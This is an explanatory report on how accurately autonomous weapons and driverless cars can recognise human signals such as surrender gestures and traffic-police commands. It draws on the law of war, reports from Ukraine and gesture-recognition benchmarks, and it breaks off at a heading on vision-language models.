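# Accuracy thresholds for autonomous systems that interpret human signals

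## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Autonomous systems are machines that act without a person directing each step. Some of them work among people, who communicate by gesture, posture, sound and dress, and some of these signals change what a machine may lawfully do. If a soldier facing an armed robot drops his rifle, leaves cover and raises his hands, the law of war forbids attacking him from that moment. If a police officer waves a driverless car through a red light, the officer's direction overrides the light and the car should go. In both cases the machine has to detect an arm movement, work out what the person means by it, and then do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done.

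An accuracy threshold is the level of reliability at this task that a system must reach before people depend on it. People have to choose that level and devise a test that could show whether a given machine reaches it. It is also an open question whether the standard should be perfection or the performance of an ordinary soldier or driver. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) took up the surrender case in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* when, by his account, almost nothing had been published on it. He granted for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could often tell military objects from civilian ones, and asked whether they could also tell when an enemy had stopped fighting.

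### Human signals and protected people

A human signal is a gesture, posture, sound, marking or act that a person uses to convey an intention or status, and its meaning depends on context. Examples are raised hands, a white flag, a traffic officer's whistle and a red cross on a sleeve. A wave from an officer in the middle of a junction instructs drivers, but the same wave from a man on the pavement may be meant for a taxi. Signals of surrender are even harder to interpret because the convention varies between forces and an enemy may be bluffing.

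Surrender gets its legal weight from Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article, which Sparrow quotes, protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he then stops fighting and does not try to escape. Such a fighter is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), as are fighters who are captured, unconscious or disabled by wounds.

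Combatants can abuse this kind of protection. Perfidy is inviting an enemy to trust in legal protection in order to betray that trust. The standard example is feigned surrender, in which a soldier puts up his hands, waits for the other side to stop firing, and then shoots.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, uses the term for any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, based on sensor readings and a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle.

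Both definitions concern how a weapon selects and engages targets, so a drone that flies itself but fires only at a target that a person has picked is not an autonomous weapon under either. The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can attack without waiting for that operator. The ICRC counts landmines, which need no artificial intelligence, as autonomous weapons, but the American directive does not apply to mines.

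International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people often conflate the various terms for autonomy. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the current American directive says "operator" where the 2012 version said "human operator", though it still defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether this deadline had left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. No updated directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

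For surrender, the gap between activation and attack matters most. A commander launches the weapon while the enemy is still fighting, but one of them may have surrendered by the time it arrives. The ICRC stresses that the user of such a weapon cannot know in advance whom it will strike, or exactly when and where, and that a person's protected status can change rapidly before a strike. Unless someone is watching and can intervene in time, only the machine can recognise the surrender, and a landmine, the extreme case, cannot do so at all.

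According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today target missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, usually where no civilians are present and almost always under live human supervision. The example of a robot confronting an infantryman therefore mainly concerns weapons that armed forces might field against people in the future, whereas driverless cars are already on the road. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

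### The four outcomes

In any encounter the signal is either present or absent, and the system either reports it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | Surrender to an armed robot | Officer's wave at a red light |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present, system recognises it | The weapon holds fire | The car goes |
| Signal present, system misses it (missed signal) | The weapon attacks a person who has given up | The car stays put and blocks the road |
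| Signal absent, system reports one (false recognition) | The weapon spares an enemy who is still fighting | The car drives into crossing traffic |
| Signal absent, system reports none | The weapon treats the soldier as a fighter | The car waits for green |

The miss rate is the share of real signals that the system fails to recognise. Its denominator contains only real signals, so encounters in which nobody tried to surrender do not affect it.

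If an autonomous weapon misses a surrender, it may kill the person who gave the signal. If it recognizes a surrender that nobody made, the enemy it spares can go on to kill the soldiers or civilians it was there to protect. When an officer waves a car through a red light, a car that misses the signal causes a delay, which matters if an ambulance is behind it. A car that responds to a wave nobody gave endangers its passengers and the crossing drivers. If the officer instead holds up a palm against a green light, missing the signal is the dangerous error. Whether misses are worse than false recognitions therefore depends on the signal and on what the machine does when it sees one.

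Feigned surrender fits the table badly, because the person makes a real surrender gesture without intending to surrender. A weapon that holds fire in response is correct if its task is to recognise the gesture, but has made a false recognition if its task is to recognise the intention. Testers need to decide which task they are scoring before they start, or two teams could report different error rates for the same behaviour by the same machine.

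The labels "false positive" and "false negative" cause worse confusion. When a system looks for a signal, "positive" means that the signal is present, so a missed surrender is a false negative. Sparrow uses the term this way. But papers on target recognition, the detection of tanks, ships or soldiers in sensor data, often use "positive" to mean "target present". Under that convention, a weapon that classifies a surrendering soldier as a legitimate target has produced a false positive. A reader who assumes that the labels mean the same thing in both cases will mistake the rate of wrongful attacks for the rate of needless restraint.

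Even after correcting the labels, a reader can misinterpret an accuracy figure. If a paper scores a detector only on whether it finds soldiers, flagging a soldier with his hands up counts as a true positive. The detector's accuracy, however high, then doesn't measure whether it can recognize surrender. Sparrow distinguishes picking out human beings and identifying them as enemy troops from the much harder task of telling that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands.

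### Decision threshold and deployment threshold

Recognition software can produce a probability instead of a plain yes or no, and its designers then have to specify what the system should do at each level. The decision threshold is the probability at which a system acts, holds back or asks for help in a single case. A weapon might hold fire once the probability of surrender passes a fairly low value. A car might need a high probability that an officer is waving it on before it enters a junction against the light. The relative harm of the two errors, detecting a signal that isn't there and missing one that is, determines where the threshold should be.

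Moving the decision threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other without making the software better at reading people. A weapon that holds fire on weaker evidence of surrender will miss fewer surrenders but spare more enemies who are still fighting. A weapon that never fires will attack no surrendering soldiers, but the Department of Defense rules out that approach. In its directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and does not mean never engaging a target.

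Designers can also set two cut-off points and have the system hand the doubtful cases between them to a person, which is called deferral. Deferral works only if a person can be reached and has time to review the case. Sparrow points out that armed forces want autonomous weapons largely for situations in which communications fail or events move too fast for humans to decide.

The deployment threshold is the reliability that a system must demonstrate before anyone may use it. Officials apply it once to the system as a whole, and again only if the system or its task changes substantially. It concerns rates over many encounters, such as the share of staged surrenders that the system missed in testing. It also applies to the specific places, times, targets and circumstances for which officials have approved the system, because a low miss rate in open desert by daylight is not evidence that the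 system will be reliable in a town at night.

A single mistaken attack does not prove that officials set the deployment threshold too low, since any threshold short of perfection allows for some errors. Officials could not insist on proof of perfection either, because, as Sparrow notes, a system that has never failed may still fail tomorrow. The American directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing how "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" are set for autonomy in weapons, but it contains no figure. When the Department of Defense announced the directive, it said that a weapon must have demonstrated "appropriate" performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

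The two thresholds are connected because the miss rate that testers measure depends on the decision threshold used in the test. Approval therefore makes sense only if the decision threshold stays fixed. If a unit in the field later raises the probability of surrender required for its weapon to hold fire, the weapon will miss more surrenders than it did in the trials, and the test result will no longer apply.

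Mechanical reliability differs from both. It means that the equipment works as built, without a jammed motor, a dead sensor or a software crash. A weapon can work mechanically, hit the person it aimed at, and still kill someone who had surrendered, because it misread him. The word "reliability" in military documents can refer to any of these kinds. The American directive uses a broad notion of failure that includes malfunctions and coding errors as well as decoys, spoofing and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Under that definition, an attack on someone whose surrender the system missed should count as an unintended engagement even if every component worked, provided the commander did not mean to attack people who had surrendered.

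### Base rate, calibration and human baseline

The base rate is the share of all encounters in which the signal is present. When real signals are rare, most of a system's reports of a signal may be wrong even if it seldom raises a false alarm, because it has so many opportunities to raise one. A low base rate also makes overall accuracy, the share of all encounters that the system judges correctly, a poor measure of how well it detects the signal. If hardly anyone surrenders, a weapon that never reports a surrender will still judge nearly all encounters correctly.

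The base rate in a trial may differ greatly from the one in the field, and the weapon itself can change the rate in the field. Sparrow expects that if troops learned that a gesture would save them from a machine unable to recognise perfidy, they would make the gesture whenever they were vulnerable and resume fighting once the machine had gone.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a system states and how often it is right. To check it, testers take all the cases where the system gave roughly the same probability of surrender and count how many were surrenders. If the share matches the stated probability, at both high and low values, the system is well calibrated. Decision thresholds depend on calibration because a rule that makes a weapon hold fire above a certain probability of surrender is only as reliable as that probability. A system can be calibrated without being skillful.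 If it ignored its sensors and always reported the base rate, it would be calibrated but useless for telling surrenders from other behavior.

The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task under comparable conditions. Such conditions are hard to arrange, because a soldier who sees an enemy step out of a doorway has different information and a different amount of time from a drone filming the same man from high above, and only the soldier feels fear. The baseline also depends on which people are measured. Sparrow observes that soldiers often fail to recognise surrender, and that some are negligent or do not try. Volunteers who study video clips in a quiet room would show how well people can read the signal when they make the effort, but their miss rate would leave out the misses of soldiers who never looked.

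## Why surrender and similar signals are hard to read

Sparrow thinks a machine could in principle recognise surrender, since people can, but in 2015 he expected the task to stay difficult for perhaps several decades. This was partly because machines were poor at perceiving their surroundings, and partly because even a machine with perfect eyesight would have to work out what a person meant by a gesture. Computer vision has since improved, which eases the first problem but does much less to solve the second.

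### Seeing what a person is doing

Early roboticists found that robots struggled to build a model of the world from sensor data, though they had expected reasoning and planning to be the hard part. Smoke, fog and bad light make the task harder in war. Sparrow conceded that some military targets are still fairly easy to pick out. Every ship has its own acoustic profile, for instance, and hardly anything civilian resembles a submarine. He even sketched a rule for finding enemy infantry by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

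That rule would detect a soldier but not his surrender. If he drops his rifle at his feet and raises his hands, the warm body and the firearm are still within half a metre of each other, so the rule classifies him as an enemy. To recognise the surrender, a system has to track his actions over several seconds, and a wall or a bad viewing angle can hide some of them.

Some protected people give no signal. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), a proposal for protecting medics and wounded soldiers from autonomous weapons, points out that most legally protected people carry no emblem. A weapon would have to infer from camera or infrared images that someone is wounded, unarmed or surrendering. Visible injury isn't enough, because a wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons against their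 legal critics, adds that an observer's ability to judge a person's status depends on the observer's position. Infantrymen clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before they fire, while a helicopter crew above the same trench usually cannot.

### From the gesture to the intention

Because conventions of surrender vary, and the two sides in a war may understand them differently, Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is at bottom a matter of recognising an intention. He finds three intentions in it:

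1. The person intends to stop fighting and to place himself under the enemy's control.
2. He intends to signal this, so that others perceive it.
3. He intends to make the signal so plain that anyone who failed to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable.

A soldier who waves a grey rag at dusk may well have the first two intentions, but an attacker who missed the rag would have some excuse. Sparrow requires the third intention because surrender is what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a performative, an act that brings something about by declaring it, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. If certain conditions hold, above all that the person really means to stop fighting, the signal of surrender is itself the surrender. The signal has to be unmistakable because it immediately turns a legitimate target into an illegitimate one.

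Accuracy in detecting surrender depends partly on timing, because a soldier's status can change within seconds. If a weapon detects his surrender just after firing, it has attacked a protected person. A three-second delay in identifying a tank is only a delay, since the tank will not become something else during the engagement.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that recognising surrender does not require mind reading. Under Article 41, a surrendering fighter must clearly express his intention, and his enemy has no duty to guess at an unexpressed one. Recognised gestures of surrender also come with acts that remove the fighter's ability to do harm, such as laying down a weapon. According to the paper, machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and some autonomous platforms already do.

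The two positions are closer than they look, because Sparrow's third intention is the same duty of clarity, described from the side of the person surrendering. If the law requires only a clear public act, a machine has to recognise that act but doesn't have to infer private thoughts, which makes the task much easier. However, an act is clear only to an observer who knows the convention behind it, and a person can clearly signal surrender without meaning it.

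### Conventions on land, at sea and in the air

Most of the conventions below come from Sparrow, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is the source for infantrymen's calls and warships' lowered flags.

| Setting | Usual signs of surrender |
|---|---|
| Infantry | Soldiers lay down their weapons, leave cover and raise their hands, show a white flag, or call out |
| Tanks | The crew turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and gets out on top of the tank or beside it |
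| Submarines | The crew announces surrender by underwater telephone, or surfaces and flies a white flag while the sailors go on deck or into the boats |
| Warships | The crew lowers the ship's flag or signals with flags and lights |
| Aircraft | No widely agreed signal, according to Sparrow |

Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly recognise the signs that tanks, submarines and ships give, because the signs are large and a whole crew makes them together. Infantry in towns or jungle are the hardest case, because the view is worst there and the meaning of a movement depends most on context.

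The last row is in dispute. Sparrow infers from the lack of a convention that recognising surrender is effectively not a problem in air-to-air combat. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists waggling the wings as a way for an aircraft to surrender. If that is right, a weapon that targets aircraft must be able to recognise this movement, and Sparrow's exemption fails. Engineers could probably build a detector for it, but someone must first decide whether the movement counts as surrender.

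### Feigned surrender

Perfidy makes the problem harder. Sparrow explains that armed forces may lawfully attack people who are making the gestures of surrender when it is reasonable to conclude that the gestures are a trick. To act as a competent soldier would, a machine must therefore judge whether the gesture is sincere as well as recognise it, and Sparrow considers judging sincerity much harder.

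Suppose soldiers raise their hands, an autonomous weapon breaks off its attack, and the soldiers immediately open fire. The weapon could plausibly recognise this as perfidy after the event. A second surrender by the same soldiers is harder to judge. Before attacking, the weapon would need very high confidence that the first surrender was a deliberate deception and that the soldiers have the same intention now. They may since have run out of ammunition or lost the officer who ordered the trick.

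Designers could avoid the question of whether a surrender is sincere by making the weapon hold fire at every gesture of surrender. Enemy troops could then stop it from firing by faking surrender, and Sparrow adds that those who do so might escape punishment. Unless the weapon records or transmits its sensor data, no human will learn of the deception, and if it cannot transmit, the evidence may be lost when the enemy destroys it. The alternative is a weapon that sometimes fires despite the gesture, which will sometimes kill people who meant to surrender. Better gesture recognition cannot remove this choice, because someone faking surrender can make the same gesture as someone who means it.

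A stricter test of conduct would help somewhat. If the weapon holds fire only once a soldier has thrown his rifle out of reach, he is less able to resume fighting, whatever he intends. However, the weapon may then attack someone who sincerely raised his hands but was too frightened or too badly hurt to throw his rifle away.

### Surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners

Surrender normally ends with the victor taking the defeated into custody, which most weapons cannot do. Sparrow argues that troops who know this may still surrender to a machine in good faith, survive, and find that nobody comes to collect them. He thinks they would then be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. If this happened repeatedly, their enemies might come to treat every surrender to a machine as perfidious, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

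The military ethicist Stephen Coleman, as Sparrow reads him, holds that nobody can surrender unless a unit is able to accept the surrender and take control of those surrendering. On that view, surrender to an autonomous weapon would probably be impossible, so the weapon would not need to recognise it. Sparrow rejects this solution because he thinks sending such a weapon to roam in search of targets would come too close to the forbidden order that there be no survivors.

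Lawyers have argued for years about whether ground troops can surrender to an aircraft. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American majors who teach law at military colleges, review the dispute in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). Some lawyers hold that troops can never effectively surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take them into custody. During the Iraq War, the crew of an Apache helicopter killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that ground forces "cannot surrender to aircraft". The predominant view, which Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte share, is that it depends on the circumstances. They compare a drone operator who leads a Russian soldier towards Ukrainian lines to a lone infantryman sent out to escort prisoners, and they consider this enough control even if the drone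 is unarmed. But their argument depends on the operator seeing the raised hands, acknowledging them and showing the way, and an autonomous weapon built only to find and strike targets would do none of this.

### When the stronger side makes a signal unnecessary

Article 41 also protects anyone who is "in the power of an adverse Party", whether or not they have surrendered. Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that this covers more soldiers than people usually suppose, including some who are healthy and armed and have signalled nothing.

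Umbrello and Wood imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the First Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in empty desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no anti-tank weapons and no visible means of calling for help. Because they cannot harm the tanks, Umbrello and Wood consider them out of combat, and the tank crews may not simply kill them. If Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis face even worse odds, but they are lawful targets again because they can kill somebody. Soldiers must be powerless to harm their enemy, and not merely defenceless, to be out of combat. Otherwise every air strike on troops who could not shoot back would be unlawful.

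The same reasoning applies to an autonomous weapon. In another of their cases, a fully autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, is on its way to kill an insurgent leader when it passes over a heavily armed company isolated in the hills. The company cannot harm the drone, so the drone arguably may not attack it. If the commander has also sent a team of Navy SEALs by road and they run into the company, the drone may attack. The men in the hills might look the same in both cases, so even great skill at reading posture would not give the right answer. The machine would also need information about its own vulnerability, the reach of the enemy's weapons and the position of its own side's troops.

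It follows that the better armed and protected a machine is, the more often its opponents will be people it must not attack. A heavily armoured assault robot may meet many more of them than a lightly built drone. Umbrello and Wood therefore want a separate standard for each type of weapon that commanders can change as the battle develops. They admit that such calculations are not technically plausible at present.

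Umbrello and Wood partly concede a weak point in their argument. Armies may lawfully bomb a train carrying tanks and their crews to the front, although the crews can harm nobody at that moment. Umbrello and Wood don't answer this directly, but reply that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. A deeper problem is that the argument doesn't settle how far ahead an attacker may look. The company in the hills is harmless to the drone today but could ambush a patrol next week. Umbrello and Wood would treat fighters in a contested city as still in combat because those fighters could harm civilians there, so the argument already extends beyond the immediate fight. Without an agreed time limit, two careful readers could classify the same company differently.

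### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have been surrendering to Ukrainian machines since at least November 2022, when Ukraine's defence ministry published a video of one case. It came from a programme called "I Want to Live". Articles of War describes the procedure. The soldier makes contact through a hotline and goes to an agreed place, where he faces a small drone and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then flies it towards Ukrainian troops while he follows. A remote human operator reads the signal, and arranging the surrender in advance removes most of the ambiguity before the two sides meet.

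Surrenders in the middle of a fight follow these conventions less closely. The Kyiv Independent (2025) reported that in July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade released footage of an undated attack in the Kharkiv region in which it used only aerial drones and ground robots. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, the Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender as a robot approached their wrecked dugout. People in the Ukrainian forces read the message remotely through a drone, and drones then guided two prisoners to Ukrainian lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gave a different version of what appears to be the same event, in which the robot broadcast a demand to surrender and 17 Russians came out with their hands up, so the number of prisoners is uncertain. None of the conventions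 above includes a handwritten sign, and a system that recognized only raised hands and white flags would have missed it.

Two cases from January 2026 are easy to mistake for robots recognising surrender. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) describes a robot carrying a Russian away from the front, but Ukrainian forces had already captured him. Later that month, a video showed three Russians surrendering to an armed ground robot, the Droid TW-7.62. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* reports that they took off their gear and lay down beside the robot, which it calls autonomous. However, dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* (2026) credits the capture to the robot's operator, and the manufacturer said the mission was "completed remotely". The robot has software that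 detects and tracks targets, but recognising surrender is a different function. Most likely, the operator watched the men give up and held fire.

In March 2026 a Ukrainian instructor said that Russians near Huliaipole had surrendered to machine-gun fire without knowing it came from a robot. Ukrainian soldiers following the robot took them captive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). Nothing in the account suggests that a remote operator had to interpret a gesture.

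The largest case is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the Donetsk region in which Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians by early October 2026. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, describe heavily armed robots that Ukrainian forces dropped more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled from distant command centres. CNN, their employer, could not verify the claims or the video, which shows human captors guarding the prisoners. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the corps's chief of staff attributed the surrenders to encirclement and hunger. Whole units apparently surrendered on their commanders' orders and came out with their officers. He described no role for robots in the surrender itself, and it is unclear who first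 recognised that the Russians were surrendering, so Vivaldi is weak evidence about reading signals through a machine.

He also said that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering. A soldier in that position has reason to hide his surrender signal from his own side, though the law expects him to make it clear to the enemy.

These accounts show that people will surrender to machines, and that an operator can recognise the signal through a drone's camera at least some of the time. None of them describes software that recognised a surrender and held fire on its own. Nobody can calculate a miss rate, because most of the reports come from Ukrainian units or a manufacturer, who publicise successes, and a surrender that an operator overlooked would probably go unreported.

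### When observers disagree about the right answer

To score a system, testers need a label for each encounter that states whether the person was really surrendering. Observers can disagree about that label for different reasons. Two people watching a blurred clip may disagree about whether a man dropped his rifle, and a sharper camera might settle it. They may also agree about the rifle but disagree about whether he meant to give up. In the Apache case, the insurgents were plainly trying to surrender, and more footage would not resolve the dispute over whether the law allowed them to surrender to a helicopter.

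Disagreement between experts can greatly change a system's measured miss rate. Suppose two experts label 100 clips. The first marks 20 as surrenders, and the second marks those 20 and 10 more. A system that reports exactly the first expert's 20 has a miss rate of zero by the first expert's labels, but 33 percent by the second's, because it missed 10 of 30 surrenders. Testers could discard the 10 disputed clips, but their result would then cover only the encounters that people find easy to interpret.

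How often qualified observers disagree about real encounters matters a great deal here, but the legal and philosophical work gives no figure. Umbrello and Wood accept that there will continue to be "reasonable disagreement" about when one side is in the other's power. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte document a split among lawyers over surrender to aircraft. Neither work measures how often such disagreement would change a label.

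Staged trials avoid part of the difficulty because testers tell each actor whether to surrender, so they know what he intends. But those instructions cannot settle a case like the riflemen facing the tanks, where testers would first have to choose one reading of the law. The machine's score would then measure its agreement with that choice.

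## How accurately machines read gestures, posture and intent

Most of the useful measurements come from tests of how well machines recognise the gestures of traffic police. One of the best recent systems labels about 93 percent of short video segments correctly, but misses the "stop" signal in about one in eleven of the segments that show it. Accuracy is lower when the officer stands side-on or the light is poor, and can be much lower when a system has to interpret a gesture in context instead of just naming it.

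### From camera to judgement

A recognition system typically detects a person, estimates their body position, classifies their movement over time and then infers what they intend. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes a system for Chinese traffic-police gestures that stops after classifying the movement.

Each video frame goes to MediaPipe, a program that finds a human body and marks its joints. It found a body in all but 563 of 134,424 frames (99.6 percent). Detection gets harder when the person is far away or partly hidden, and if the program misses someone, the later stages have no joint positions to analyze.

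Pose estimation then reduces the body to 17 joints. For each joint, the system records its position, its recent movement and MediaPipe's confidence score for that position. Wrists and elbows convey most of a traffic command's meaning, but darkness, blur, distance and obstructions make them hard to locate. RSC-GestureNet therefore gives less weight to joints with low confidence scores. When Li and colleagues removed this weighting from one version of the system, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 89.8 percent.

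A stick figure also leaves out a lot, including whether the person is holding anything. *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025) tested the same action classifier with different inputs. Accuracy was 83.0 percent with flat stick figures estimated from video, 85.0 percent with three-dimensional ones from a depth sensor, and 86.1 percent with richer features taken from the video.

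RSC-GestureNet classifies each movement from a sequence of 32 frames, or about two seconds, because some commands share an arm position and differ only in motion. Many of its remaining errors occur while the officer is moving from one command to another. A longer sequence would supply more evidence but take longer to collect, and a dataset's labels can hide that delay. In TPGR, an older set of 21 acted police-gesture videos, the labels deliberately start late to give models more time. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, warns that this may reward late recognition. A weapon that scored well on such labels could still fire before recognising a surrender.

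RSC-GestureNet chooses among eight commands and "no gesture", but does not infer intent. It treats the figure as an officer addressing the car. A similar system for soldiers might report "both arms raised" without determining whether the man was surrendering or climbing over a wall.

Errors accumulate across the four stages. If each stage were right 97 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 89 percent of cases (0.97⁴). In practice the errors are correlated, because conditions such as darkness make every stage harder at once, so testers have to measure the accuracy of the whole chain.

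### Traffic-police gestures

Li, Gao and Fu tested their system on CTPGesture v1, a public set of videos of officers performing Chinese traffic commands. *GestureFuse* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by a team with some of the same members, combined two classifiers and tested them on a newer version of the dataset. Both teams scored overlapping stretches of video, called windows.

| | *RSC-GestureNet* | *GestureFuse* |
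|---|---|---|
| Test data | 16,758 windows, CTPGesture v1 | 1,965 windows from five recordings, CTPGesture v2 |
| Classes | Eight commands and "no gesture" | Eight commands and "no gesture" |
| Frames used | Past and present only | Past, present and future |
| Overall accuracy | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 91.7% | 82.1% |
| "Stop" windows read as "no gesture" | 8.5% | 22% |

The F1 score for a class accounts for both missed signals and false recognitions, and macro-F1 averages the class scores with equal weight. The equal weighting matters because officers give no command in much of the footage. On the first dataset, a program that always output "no gesture" would have an accuracy of 56.6 percent but a macro-F1 of only 8.0 percent.

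RSC-GestureNet had its lowest F1 score on "stop". The system missed about 46 of the 513 "stop" windows in the test. It also reported "stop" in roughly 109 windows where the officer was doing something else, so about one in five of its "stop" reports was wrong. Lane-changing commands had a higher miss rate, 11.6 percent, but far fewer false reports.

The system produces a new answer every four frames, so it can miss a window and still recognize the command. When the command changed, the system gave the correct one within ten answers, or about 2.7 seconds, 98.8 percent of the time. Accuracy per command is probably more relevant for a car approaching a junction slowly, while accuracy per window matters more for a weapon that could fire on a single wrong answer.

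Li and colleagues trained the system with an extra penalty for reading "stop" as a command to move, and they note that it now most often misreads "stop" as "no gesture". The penalty doesn't cover this error, which can have the same result. If the traffic light is green, a car that detects no gesture will drive on, as it would if it had read "forward".

When the system could defer on the tenth of windows in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest was 3.2 percent, less than half its rate on all windows.

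*When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on how driverless cars should behave when stopping is unsafe, cites a neural network that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, with a decision time of about 0.6 seconds. The paper adds that researchers test such methods under controlled conditions with a limited, standard set of gestures.

### Viewpoint, darkness and unfamiliar recordings

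The direction the officer faces strongly affects recognition. In *GestureFuse*, macro-F1 was 89 percent from the front and 83 percent from behind, but 78 and 75 percent from the two sides. From the side, the body can hide one arm. Officers at a junction often stand side-on to some of the traffic, and a surrendering soldier may be facing one attacker while another attacker's camera is on him.

To test the effect of darkness, Li, Gao and Fu artificially darkened frames from three test videos and ran pose estimation again. RSC-GestureNet's macro-F1 was 81 percent on these frames and 88 percent on frames with added motion blur. It was 91.7 percent on the full test, but the three videos may not be typical of the whole set, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of poor light. When the team corrupted the joint data directly instead of the images, macro-F1 stayed above 90 percent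 even at the highest severity. This suggests that a test that skips pose estimation can miss much of the harm that poor light does.

Neither study reports results for smoke, different clothing or measured distances. Stick figures should make a classifier less sensitive to uniform colour, but they would not help much if a poncho hid the elbows.

Adapting a system to a new task can also make its probabilities less reliable. *GestureFuse* adapted RSC-GestureNet to the newer recordings and had it report the officer's orientation as well as the command, for a total of 33 classes. The adapted system was 74 percent accurate, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 24 percentage points on average. The gap was 4 points for the GestureFuse system on its own nine classes. Part of the difference must come from the larger number of classes, but a decision threshold based on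 the adapted system's probabilities would still be badly misplaced.

### Pedestrians about to cross

Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross is a different task from obeying an officer's signal. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) distinguish a person's intention about his own actions from his intention about what others should do. A pedestrian who steps towards the kerb shows the first kind, an officer who waves a car on shows the second, and a person who surrenders shows both.

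Crossing prediction usually has two classes, crossing and not crossing, and researchers can check a prediction by watching what the pedestrian does next. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes the two most popular datasets, JAAD and PIE. JAAD has 346 clips from North America and Europe in varied weather. PIE has almost ten times as many frames but covers only Toronto in clear weather. Accuracy on JAAD depends heavily on which version researchers use. One subset is mostly people who are crossing or about to cross, while the full set adds 2,100 pedestrians who are away from the road and not crossing. A model could raise its accuracy on the full set just by getting these easy cases right.

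Performance on new data is the weak point. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), which reports the best results so far on the JAAD and PIE datasets, also reports that many earlier models overfit: they learned peculiarities of one dataset and did worse on another. Its remedy is to train on both datasets together and test on each separately. The new model generalises better than its rivals under this procedure, but it has already trained on data from both datasets. A harder test would use data from a city that was not in the training data.

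Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, gave the same task to models that take both images and text. Adding the car's speed and wording the prompt to draw attention to time improved accuracy by up to 19.8 percent, and automatically optimised prompts added a further 12.5 percent. If wording matters this much, a test result applies only to the model with the prompt used in the test, and changing the prompt after approval would require a new test.

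Bossen and colleagues cite a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly in only 2.7 percent of crossings, or 27 in every 1,000. A system that recognised all 27 signals but also reported a signal in 5 percent of the other crossings would produce about 49 false recognitions, so most of its reports would be wrong.

### People seen from drones

A drone's camera makes every stage of recognition harder. *ATRACT* (2026), a project on using robots and drones to help sort casualties by urgency, lists changing viewpoints, motion blur, obstructions and the small size of people in the frame as difficulties. From directly above, the body also hides parts of itself, so the camera may show only a helmet and shoulders when a soldier on the ground would see two raised arms.

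UAV-Human, the largest of the common datasets, shows 119 people performing 155 actions in 45 settings, by day and by night. Researchers train systems on 89 of these people and test them on the other 30, so a system can't succeed by memorising individuals. *Heatmap Pooling Network* reports 22,476 clips, while *Beyond the Horizon* (2025) reports 67,428 video sequences. The second number is exactly three times the first, probably because it counts recordings of the same actions by three sensors.

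Drone-Action is much smaller, with 240 clips of 13 outdoor actions. Random guessing among equally common actions would be right about 8 percent of the time with 13 classes and 0.6 percent with 155, so scores on the two sets are not comparable. The usual measure, top-1 accuracy (how often the system's first choice is right), also does not show the miss rate for any single action. For surrender, the useful figure would be how often the system misses raised arms at a given camera height and angle, preferably with the person half hidden.

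### Vision-language models

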